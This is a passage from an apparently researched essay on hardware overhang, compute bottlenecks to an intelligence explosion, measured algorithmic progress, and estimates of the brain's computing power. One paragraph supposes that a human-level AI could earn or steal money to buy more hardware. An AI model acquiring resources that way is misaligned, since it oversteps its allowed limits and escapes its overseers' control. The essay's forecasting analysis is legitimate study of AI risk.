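The early case is smooth only if each copy keeps needing the same amount of hardware. If better programs halve the requirement every year, the number of copies in the example doubles one and a half times a year instead of once every two years, and the ten copies of year 0 become 10,000 in less than seven years. Growth could be faster still if the AIs themselves do the research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concentrates on this possibility because developers can use better software almost immediately, while they usually have to wait years for the factories and construction that better hardware requires. According to the paper, preliminary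 evidence suggests that software alone could drive an explosion.

Whether it could depends partly on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers to experiment on. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this as a number σ, which is above 1 if labour can replace compute fairly easily and below 1 if it can't. Two other numbers matter. One, φ, describes how much past improvements help with further ones, and the other, λ, describes how strongly progress responds to more research effort. With a fixed stock of chips, progress can accelerate without limit only if

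φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1,
φ > 1, when σ is below 1.

The second condition is so demanding that, if it held, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, and they have not. So if σ is below 1, Shulman and Sandberg were probably right that hardware would hold back an early explosion.

But software progress could still speed up a great deal before reaching a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a model in which σ is about 0.83. In that model, with unlimited superintelligent researchers and no new chips, software progress levels off at about 30 times its current pace, so ten years of progress would take four months. Ten copies of an AI, as in the first row of the table, would stay far below that ceiling, so scarce hardware does make the early case gentler, at least at first.

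### How the idea spread

Chalmers reached his view of the bottleneck before the Munich talk, and Shulman and Sandberg cited him as a critic of the hardware argument. But their arguments weren't independent, because Chalmers thanks Shulman for comments on his paper. Chalmers also thought hardware would matter after the breakthrough. He argued that AIs more intelligent than people would run on machines much faster than brains, so each further step should be quicker than the last. He repeated a simple calculation of how far this might go. If human-level AIs take two years to design a computer twice as fast, and then do their work on it, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. An infinite series of these doublings would take four years in total, though Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would stop it at some point.

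His footnotes also record that Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. By 2010 he had marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the date or the reasoning.

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and his colleague Anna Salamon wrote that more hardware doesn't produce machine intelligence by itself but contributes in several ways. It speeds up existing brute-force methods, lets researchers try more designs and process larger datasets, and expands the whole field. They cited Moravec's 1976 essay for the first effect and Shulman and Sandberg for the last.

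Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) later described the overhang, without the surrounding argument, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article for general readers. They asked readers to suppose that Moore's law continues while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". When somebody finds them, there could be enough cheap computing power for AIs to outnumber people quickly, and for some to run thousands or millions of times faster than a human mind.

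The idea reached its largest audience in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wrote that the fastest supercomputers were just coming within the range of plausible estimates for the brain. By then he was less interested in when human-level AI would arrive than in how quickly it would improve afterwards, which he expressed as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

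Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low for hardware, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines. It could be very low for algorithms if a single missing insight turned up after everything else was ready. He concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

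The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized Bostrom's use of the hardware record. Bostrom suggested that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computing systems every 18 months. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the effort was increasing, because the industry kept putting more work into designing chips. In a second summary of the paper, Thorstad adds that fifty years of faster hardware brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance seems to have been rising. Sandberg had used much the same record to show that software was the bottleneck, but his conclusion depends on the assumption that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, and the record does not fit easily with that assumption.

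Apart from Chalmers, the people who spread the idea came from two small organizations, the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director and Sandberg a researcher, so their agreement isn't evidence of a wider consensus. Some people also still believed the hardware argument. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that revived optimism about human-level AI was based on the belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power in 20 to 30 years and that software would "not lag far behind".

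### Would the hardware be sitting idle?

Members of the 2014 reading group found a gap in the argument for a late and sudden change. If computers are cheap and more computing power makes AI better, researchers will already be using a lot of computing power. One member thought it would be surprising for a project to reach human level on very little hardware and only then think of buying more. The same objection applied to Bostrom's suggestion that a new AI could improve by reading the whole internet, since its less capable predecessors would probably have read it already.

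Another member offered two replies. The first was that perhaps the right algorithm is very different from its predecessors and doesn't work at all until it is complete, so earlier programs couldn't have made use of the extra hardware. But then the overhang doesn't explain the sudden jump, and something else must. The second was that a human-level AI could perhaps earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would matter for a few people working in a basement, but much less for a government project that already had all the computers it wanted.

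Shulman and Sandberg also compared the available hardware only with running compute, and left out the much larger training compute. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, estimated that the machines used to train a human-level language model could afterwards run a million or more copies of it. A more cautious calculation gives a smaller number that is still large. If a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, like Grok 4's, takes a hundred days, the machines must deliver

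5×10²⁶ ÷ 8.6×10⁶ seconds ≈ 6×10¹⁹ FLOPS.

If the hardware had enough memory and ran as efficiently as it did in training, it could then run about 60,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, which is Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

This undermines Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion about what happens if AI arrives early. They expected the first project to have barely enough hardware to run one AI. But if a huge training run produces that AI, there will be tens of thousands of copies within days, however early it arrives.

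Training compute also weakens the argument about what happens if software arrives late. When ability depends on the size of the training run, each new generation of machines produces a somewhat better system, and developers have strong reasons to build and deploy it. Human-level AI would then replace systems only slightly below human level that already occupied the same computers. The change could still be fast, but not because of unused hardware.

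People now use "overhang" for several of these situations. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) keeps close to the original meaning, in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. In the opposite case, the software arrives while hardware is expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently. *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that some of the writer's friends gave different answers when asked what the term meant. The most common answer was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists, which is the hardware-sufficiency claim. The post also proposes a newer sense, in which there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

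### Overhang as a reason to hurry

An overhang is a gap between hardware and software, and in 2010 Sandberg considered the two ways to keep it small. Society could slow Moore's law, but he asked who would want to. Researchers could instead try to remove the software bottleneck while hardware was still scarce, but he expected that to be very hard, since anyone who knew how would already have done it. He was more hopeful about speeding up brain emulation by working on scanning and neuroscience, although emulation might get stuck on the neuroscience and create its own overhang.

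Others later turned the second option into a general case for building AI as fast as possible. If the best AI systems always use a large share of the world's computers, no single discovery can suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs, and people have time to adapt. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also objects to an overhang because cheap hardware would let small or poorly funded teams build a superintelligence. Large, well-funded developers could prevent this by spending heavily to stay at the frontier of hardware, but the paper warns that the same spending might bring AI sooner and leave less time to make it safe, so the overall risk could easily rise.

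Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the case for speed in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human abilities seemed gradual to those living through it, but it was far too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might also be clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, so that a thousand AIs could run where one had before. There seems to be plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. They add that racing ahead would not avoid an overhang, because the machines used to train an AI can run copies of it once training ends.

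Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection is about safety and doesn't depend on thresholds. They argue that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more AIs as early as possible does nothing to solve this. Someone who favours speed could reply that researchers learn from working with real systems, and that they should do so while those systems are few and weak. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a rapid series of increasingly smart AIs would teach people the necessary engineering discipline.

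They end with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2023 gave overhang as a reason for his company to move quickly. Altman then began building far more computing hardware, which they say exposed the argument as an excuse. His conduct has no bearing on whether the argument is sound, but it does conflict with the argument's logic, because extra hardware increases the number of copies that could run on the day a human-level program is ready. In the invented example, a developer who brings the discovery forward from year 20 to year 10 cuts the number of copies on the first day from 10,000 to about 320, but one who also builds thirty times as much hardware raises it back to about 10,000.

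## Measuring how much progress comes from better algorithms

The possible size of a hardware overhang depends on how quickly software improves. Until about 2010, people on both sides of the debate, including Kurzweil and Sandberg, judged that speed mostly from impressions. Over the next decade, researchers began to measure algorithmic progress, or how much less compute a task needs when methods improve. Their results matter to the claim that hardware is sufficient because better algorithms may allow a computer that is too weak to train or run a program this year to do so in five years without an upgrade.

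### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that running existing programs on faster computers would not produce human-level AI. It would also take much smarter programs, and they thought writing those required a scientific understanding of human thought that barely existed.

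AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three ways Allen and Greaves considered for getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none would succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", they wrote in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They called this effect the complexity brake and thought it slowed AI research as well as neuroscience.

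Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake" is plausible, but they didn't measure it. AI Impacts objects that slow progress and a long way to go don't by themselves rule out reaching the goal by a given date. Judging that requires estimates of both the rate of progress and the distance left, in comparable units.

Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen on 19 October. *Kurzweil Responds* complained that Allen seemed not to have read Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he had written to answer earlier criticisms, including that "software is stuck in the mud". This time Kurzweil had better evidence than his own companies' productivity. A report by US presidential advisers included measurements of a case in which software had improved far more than hardware, and The Kurzweil Library's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) had already publicized it in March.

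### A 43,000-fold speed-up

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future* in December 2010. One page of it concerns linear programming, a method for finding the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when the costs and limits are all simple sums. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had told the advisers about a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute. The advisers split the gain into two parts:

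1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms) = 43 million.

The arithmetic is right, since 82 years is about 43 million minutes. But nobody could have timed an 82-year calculation, and slides by Robert Bixby, who developed the software, suggest where the number came from. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what appears to be the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002 he started the 1988 version of his program CPLEX on a modern Pentium 4 computer, and it ran for a month while he travelled around Europe and back to Houston. On the same computer, the results were:

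| Version of CPLEX | Time to solve | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

So the factor for algorithms was measured. The 82 years almost certainly comes from multiplying 29.8 days by a round 1,000 to account for slower hardware, which gives 81.6 years. A typical computer of 1988 probably lacked the memory to hold a problem of this size.

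The larger difficulty is that this is a single problem, and Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thought it had very likely been chosen because it showed a large speed-up. Broader tests support that suspicion. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) reports that Bixby's study of linear programming up to 2001 found speed-ups of about a thousandfold each from machines and algorithms. Across 677 problems, the average speed-up from software between 1997 and 2001 was only 2.3 times, while the production-planning problem became about 90 times faster between 1997 and 2003.

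The measured rate of progress also depends on the dates chosen. *Real Time Applications* (2009) reports how long successive versions of a program took to solve a problem in planning the next day's electricity supply. The 1988 version took more than 40 hours, the 1994 version 18 minutes and the 2004 version 12 minutes. Nearly all of the gain came in the first six years, when the program switched to a different variant of its basic method. Bixby himself reported in 2015 that linear programming had made little progress since 2004.

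The advisers' other example, mixed integer programming, was better evidence, though people repeat it less often. In these problems some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks a company sends out. The advisers gave an algorithmic gain of about 30,000-fold between 1991 and 2008, which closely matches the 29,530-fold improvement Bixby found when he ran successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 real problems. By 2015 the gain since 1991 had passed a millionfold. Bixby calculated that a 1991 computer with 2015 software would beat a 2015 computer with 1991 software by a factor of about 400. He headed Gurobi, a company that sells this kind of software, so he had a reason to show large gains, but his test was much broader than Grötschel's single problem.

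Bixby's history of the field also shows that measured progress can come long after the ideas behind it. Mathematicians published several important techniques in the 1970s and 1980s, but commercial programs hardly used them until 1998. Bixby attributes a big jump in speed around then to programmers using this "theoretical backlog". A forecaster who extended the trend from those years would have been assuming that the backlog would never run out.

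None of this was close to the software that Allen and Greaves had in mind. A faster linear programming solver finds the same best plan sooner, and researchers had known how to find that plan since 1947. Nobody knew how to write even a slow program with human-level intelligence. The advisers conceded that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was hard to quantify because much of it was in the quality of the results. Thompson and Sherry later warned in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2022) that bold claims about algorithms often rest on poor data or narrow problems. Kurzweil's figure refutes the general claim that software doesn't improve exponentially, but it doesn't address the complexity brake.

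### Grace's six domains

A less selective survey came out on 2 August 2013. MIRI (2013), formerly the Singularity Institute, had asked visiting researcher Katja Grace to collect evidence on how algorithms improve, mainly to help predict how fast an AI might improve itself. Where people had run older and newer programs on the same hardware, Grace could measure the software gain directly. Elsewhere, she estimated the contribution of faster computers and subtracted it from the total progress.

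| Domain | Progress | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability: deciding whether a logical formula can be true | 5 to 15 percent a year | All of it, since the hardware was fixed |
| Games: chess | About 50 rating points a year over four decades | About half, from very noisy data |
| Games: Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
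| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research: mixed integer programming | Speed doubled every year | All of it, on fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. This range fits the middle of her table better than its ends. Hardware that doubles in speed every two years gains about 41 percent a year. Satisfiability programs improved far more slowly than that, and mixed integer programming improved much faster.

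The estimates for games depend on how much hardware speed contributes, which is difficult to determine. One book on computer chess estimated that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program look one move further ahead and adds about 200 rating points. By that estimate, hardware would account for practically all the progress between 1978 and 1989. Grace found this implausible because the best chess program of 2006 was about 200 points worse than a later version running on equivalent hardware.

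Grace also warned that her estimates were probably optimistic. The physics data came from a report written to win support for large simulations, and people are more likely to write about problems where progress is fast. This kind of selection can matter a lot. In her satisfiability data, the time to solve a problem from a set that a researcher had picked to illustrate progress fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. In competitions with 190,074 recorded results, where nobody could choose the problems after seeing the outcome, performance improved by 5 to 15 percent a year.

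Most of the domains improved fairly smoothly over periods of several years, which is evidence against the view that software advances only through rare and unpredictable insights. One exception was chess, where almost all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in a single jump in 2008.

The machine learning entry became outdated soonest. Grace quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought that programs for vision and language tended to reach a level well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. That was a reasonable reading of the data up to 2012. AI Impacts later added a note that the findings had not been updated since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

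### Training AlexNet with less compute

The first widely used measurement for modern AI came from OpenAI. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much compute later networks needed to reach the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. To match AlexNet, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the pictures.

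They trained a series of published networks, mostly with the standard settings, and counted the operations each one needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The total depends on the number of passes through the training pictures and the number of operations in each pass. The table shows how many times smaller each of these quantities was than for AlexNet, so a figure below 1 means the newer network needed more.

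| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Reduction in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, and the requirement had halved about every 16 months. If hardware efficiency had doubled every two years, it would have improved by a factor of 11 over the same seven years. The compute needed to run a network as good as AlexNet also fell, and OpenAI reports that ShuffleNet needed 18 times less after five years.

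The factor of 44 is less precise than it looks. AlexNet came within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much each network changes as it learns, a small change that often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

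Other tasks showed faster progress over shorter periods. AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games, matched its predecessor a year later with an eighth of the compute. In English-to-French translation, a new design called the transformer surpassed a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. A larger transformer needed only nine times less compute when compared with a stronger system from 2016. Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of older system. OpenAI acknowledged that it had few data points and did not know how far the trends would generalize.

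Hernandez and Brown combined their measurements with the growth of hardware use in a figure for effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and algorithms had become about 25 times more efficient, so

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million.

Algorithms had outpaced Moore's law, and that was mainly what readers remembered. But developers were also spending far more on each training run and spreading it over many more chips, so the total increase in compute was much larger than the gain from algorithms. Better algorithms accounted for fewer than 5 of the 23 doublings in effective compute.

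### Why the two contributions are hard to separate

The hardware and algorithm factors are not independent because, as Moravec had argued in 1976, researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which take compute. EfficientNet's developers, for example, used an automated search that tried many possible designs. Hernandez and Brown counted only the compute for the final training run, so the factor of 44 leaves out the compute used in the search. More efficient algorithms, in turn, let a laboratory run more experiments on the machines it already has.

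It can even be unclear whether an advance counts as hardware or software. In a 2013 email that Grace quotes, the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed AlexNet's victory to "a ridiculously efficient implementation on GPUs", the graphics chips that now dominate AI. He said the method itself was an old one that he had developed. The fast code was software, but it would have been useless without the chips.

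The value of an algorithm can also depend on how much computing people do with it. Sorting a list shows this most simply. A simple method takes about n² steps for n items, while the method known as quicksort takes about n log₂ n on average. The gain is

n² ÷ (n log₂ n) = n ÷ log₂ n,

or about 100 for a thousand items and 50,000 for a million. Somebody with a slow computer and short lists would call quicksort a useful improvement. Somebody with a fast computer and long lists would call it a revolution, even though the algorithm is the same. Grace saw a similar pattern in satisfiability, where the hardest problems improved about twice as fast as the easiest.

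### Language models

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT, applied the same approach to language models. It used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much compute the methods of different years needed to predict text equally well. The compute needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is twice as fast as for image recognition and equals a gain in efficiency of about 2.8-fold a year.

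The gain is much larger than the 49 percent a year by which Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI computing has improved since 2023. It is smaller than the fivefold yearly growth in the compute developers use for training. If both trends hold and don't overlap, effective compute grows about

5 × 2.8 = 14-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues likewise found that growing compute had contributed more to better performance than algorithms had.

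In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested whether known innovations could account for such rapid gains. They took the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 to be 22,000-fold, consistent with the earlier range. They removed important innovations from small language models one at a time and found that, together, these explained less than a factor of 10. From the published literature, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another factor of 10. The combined gain was therefore less than 100-fold, leaving most of the 22,000-fold improvement unexplained.

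Repeating the comparison at different scales revealed most of the missing progress. Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one piece at a time and carry a summary forward. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the models used more compute, just as quicksort's advantage grows with the length of the list. Extending this relationship to the largest models brought the explained gain to 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. The figure relies on extrapolation because nobody trains LSTMs with as much compute as today's largest models use.

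For somebody training a small model, eleven years of new algorithms cut the compute needed by less than a hundredfold, which is a halving every 20 months at best. The headline rate of a halving every eight months applies only to developers whose compute was also growing enormously. A large part of what earlier studies counted as algorithmic progress therefore depended on growing hardware, which is close to what Moravec had argued about robot vision. It also depended on the new algorithm, since developers using LSTMs would have gained much less from the same chips.

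### Software as the slow and unpredictable part

By 2020, algorithms had improved at rates comparable to hardware, and sometimes faster, on problems where progress could be measured. Lanier's claim in 2000 that software hardly improved while hardware improved quickly no longer held for these problems. Progress was often smooth enough to fit a trend line, so forecasters could extrapolate improvements in algorithms as well as the price of computing. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the rates from Grace and from Hernandez and Brown as starting points for her 2020 forecast.

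The old belief held up better for new abilities. All these studies measure how much less computation is needed over time for something a computer can already do, so they could not have started measuring AlexNet's level of image recognition until AlexNet existed. OpenAI said that new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than later gains in efficiency, and that a breakthrough may have reduced the computation required from "totally infeasible to merely high". A steady trend in efficiency therefore can't be used to predict when a missing idea will turn up, or to determine whether one is missing.

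The complexity brake may also be real without stopping progress. Hernandez and Brown cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip design had become much harder, but the industry sustained the exponential trend by hiring more people. Investment in AI also grew about fivefold between 2012 and 2018, which Hernandez and Brown thought was probably important for the pace they measured. Anyone who extends their curve assumes that effort will keep growing and that adding researchers will keep producing progress despite the serial bottlenecks Sandberg described.

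## The brain estimates of 2015 to 2020: had hardware already reached human level?

By 2015 forecasters had measured the price of computing and, for some problems, how fast algorithms improve, but they still lacked a good estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's estimate was right, a computer fast enough to match a brain might already cost less than a person's wages, and the absence of human-level AI would be evidence about how much hardware matters. Several researchers tried to find out whether the compute needed to run a human-level AI was already price-competitive with human labour. Most of their figures were functional estimates.

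### Three dollars an hour

In April 2015 Grace took Moravec's 100 million MIPS for the whole brain and worked out what it would cost. Sandberg and Bostrom had found a rough rule for converting the ratings of real computers, in which millions of FLOPS equal 2.3 times MIPS to the power 0.89. That gives

2.3 × (10⁸)^0.89 ≈ 3×10⁷ million FLOPS, or 3×10¹³ FLOPS.

Running one FLOPS for an hour cost about $10⁻¹³, so hardware as fast as a brain cost about $3 an hour. The same price trend implies that this cost fell below $100 an hour in about 2009. AI Impacts used $100 as a rough figure for the hourly cost of a person.

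By Grace's reasoning, a robot revolution should already have begun if Moravec's estimate and the prices were accurate and hardware was far more important than software. There was no robot revolution in 2015, so at least one of these assumptions was false, though the calculation can't show which. If the prices were accurate, then software was a serious obstacle, the brain does much more computing than Moravec believed, or both.

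Moravec expected the change only in the 2020s, when a brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000. Grace thought somebody would build an AI by the time this computing cost $1 million, because a machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker on $50 an hour should be worth about that much. A $1,000 machine that worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost 16 cents an hour and could earn several hundred times that. Grace's reasoning on this point seems better than Moravec's, and it makes the expected date more than a decade earlier.

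Other brain estimates gave later dates. Hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOPS cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015, and hardware for the emulation estimates cost up to $1 trillion an hour. Grace wanted to narrow the range because people could rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important if they were sure that hardware had passed human level and nothing much had happened.

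Computing prices have fallen since 2015, but more slowly than Grace assumed. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour for an H100 chip, one FLOPS costs about $2.4×10⁻¹⁵ an hour, some 42 times less than in 2015. If prices had fallen tenfold every four years, the rate in Grace's calculation, it would be more than 500 times cheaper. Hardware that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain now costs about 7 cents an hour, and hardware that matches Kurzweil's costs about $24.

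### Counting messages instead of operations

Moravec's figure depended on the retina being typical of the brain. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, proposed comparing brains and computers by how fast information moves inside them. Communication can slow down a big computer even when it has spare arithmetic capacity, and it might limit brains too.

The measure is traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A computer searches a large random network of points joined by lines, called edges, and its score is the number of edges it follows each second. To score a brain, AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counted each signal crossing a synapse as one edge followed. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain at 0.18×10¹⁴ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS. Computing at that rate would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The group guessed that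 the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, or between about 2022 and 2029.

AI Impacts (2015) also converted this into FLOPS. In a small number of computers, the group found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOPS. If brains have the same ratio, the low end of the range is

1.8×10¹³ ÷ (1.7×10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOPS,

and the high end is more than 3×10¹⁷. These figures are a hundred to a few thousand times Moravec's. The conversion assumes that evolution and computer designers strike the same balance between communication and arithmetic, and nobody has shown that they do.

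In 2017 AI Impacts used the converted range to estimate when human-level hardware would arrive:

T = log_R(H ÷ C).

H is the speed per dollar a machine needs to match a brain at no more than the cost of a person. C is the speed per dollar of existing hardware, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. T is the number of years until C reaches H, so a negative T means human-level hardware already exists. The group calculated H by dividing the brain's FLOPS by $2.6 million, the cost of paying a person $100 an hour for three years.

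| Quantity | AI Impacts, 2017 | Recalculated for March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H, in FLOPS per dollar | 0.4 to 13×10¹⁰ | The same |
| C, in FLOPS per dollar | 0.3 to 30×10⁹ | 1.6×10¹⁰ |
| R | 1.16 to 1.78 | 1.49 |
| T | −14 to 41 years | −3.5 to 5 years |

The range for 2017 is wide because it pairs opposite extremes. The lowest brain estimate with the best hardware gives −14 years, and the highest with the worst hardware gives 41, both assuming the slowest growth. Using full probability distributions instead of extremes, AI Impacts got −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 with a much wider set of brain estimates. It settled on a 30 percent chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would come later. Since human-level AI had not appeared, AI Impacts took the result as some evidence against hardware being much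 more important than software.

For the 2026 column, C is the cost of renting an H100 for three years, about $62,000, and R comes from Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023. Buying chips might give a somewhat better figure than renting them. On these numbers, matching a brain would take between 10 and 340 H100s and cost $24 to $810 an hour, a range that includes the $100 an hour for a person. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the estimates of the brain's computing power.

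### Comparing AI systems with parts of the brain

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared computers with the brain without counting signals. He took AI systems that did a narrow task about as well as people and asked what share of the brain does the same job. If a task occupies a thousandth of the brain but only a hundred-thousandth of a computer, the computer has about a hundred times the brain's capacity. Drexler compared the brain with a petaflop machine, which runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

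| Task | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Share of a petaflop machine | Assumed share of the brain | Implied speed of the brain (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second | 10¹⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing speech | 10⁹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 10¹³ |

Drexler concluded that petaflop machines probably exceed the brain's basic capacity, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. A petaflop machine sold for about $150,000 in 2017, and a single H100 nearly reaches that speed.

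The shares of the brain are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. For the brain to need more than 10¹⁵ FLOPS, transcribing speech would have to occupy less than a millionth of it, or fewer than 86,000 of its 86 billion neurons. A more serious problem is that the machine and the brain may not be doing the same task. Carlsmith, in his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, compares the method to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The image programs of the time sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, whereas people can probably recognize more than 10,000 kinds of object. The programs also did much worse on pictures unlike those they had trained on. When Carlsmith made a similar estimate for the visual cortex, he allowed for programs needing 10 to 1,000 times more computing to see as well as people. His results ranged from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOPS,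 so allowing for the mismatch removes much of Drexler's margin.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith was looking for a computing speed that would be enough to do everything the brain does, which need not be the lowest possible speed. He compares this to studying an old brick bridge in order to build a new one. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

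| Method | Starting point | Estimate (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons and the calculation needed to model them | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Programs that do the work of the retina or visual cortex, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and the physical cost of erasing information | At most about 7×10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | Up to 10¹⁴ by comparison with one chip, or 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ from TEPS |

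He gave most weight to the mechanistic method. Its main calculation is

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

The biggest change from earlier work is in the assumed signal rate. Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second and Kurzweil 200, but the brain doesn't have the energy for that. Carlsmith cites a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who calculated that an average of just 1.8 signals a second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. This correction alone cuts Bostrom's high estimate at least a hundredfold.

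In the simplest model, a signal adds the strength of its synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one operation. The allowance of 100 operations leaves room for currents that change over time and for learning. A program must also compute when each neuron fires. Depending on the neuron model, that takes between 100 and a million FLOPS per neuron, which again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS for 10¹¹ neurons. Carlsmith added nothing for other kinds of signalling, such as hormone-like chemicals, because most are slower or affect whole groups of cells.

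The estimate could be too low. A program that had to update every synapse each thousandth of a second, whether or not a signal arrived, would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOPS. But Carlsmith found the reasons for thinking it too high more convincing, and he illustrates one with Nvidia's V100 chip. Somebody who didn't understand the chip might count one operation for each transistor at each tick of its clock:

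2×10¹⁰ transistors × 10⁹ ticks per second = 2×10¹⁹ operations per second.

The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴. Counting its parts without knowing what they do overstates its power by a factor of 200,000, and counting synapses could lead to the same kind of mistake.

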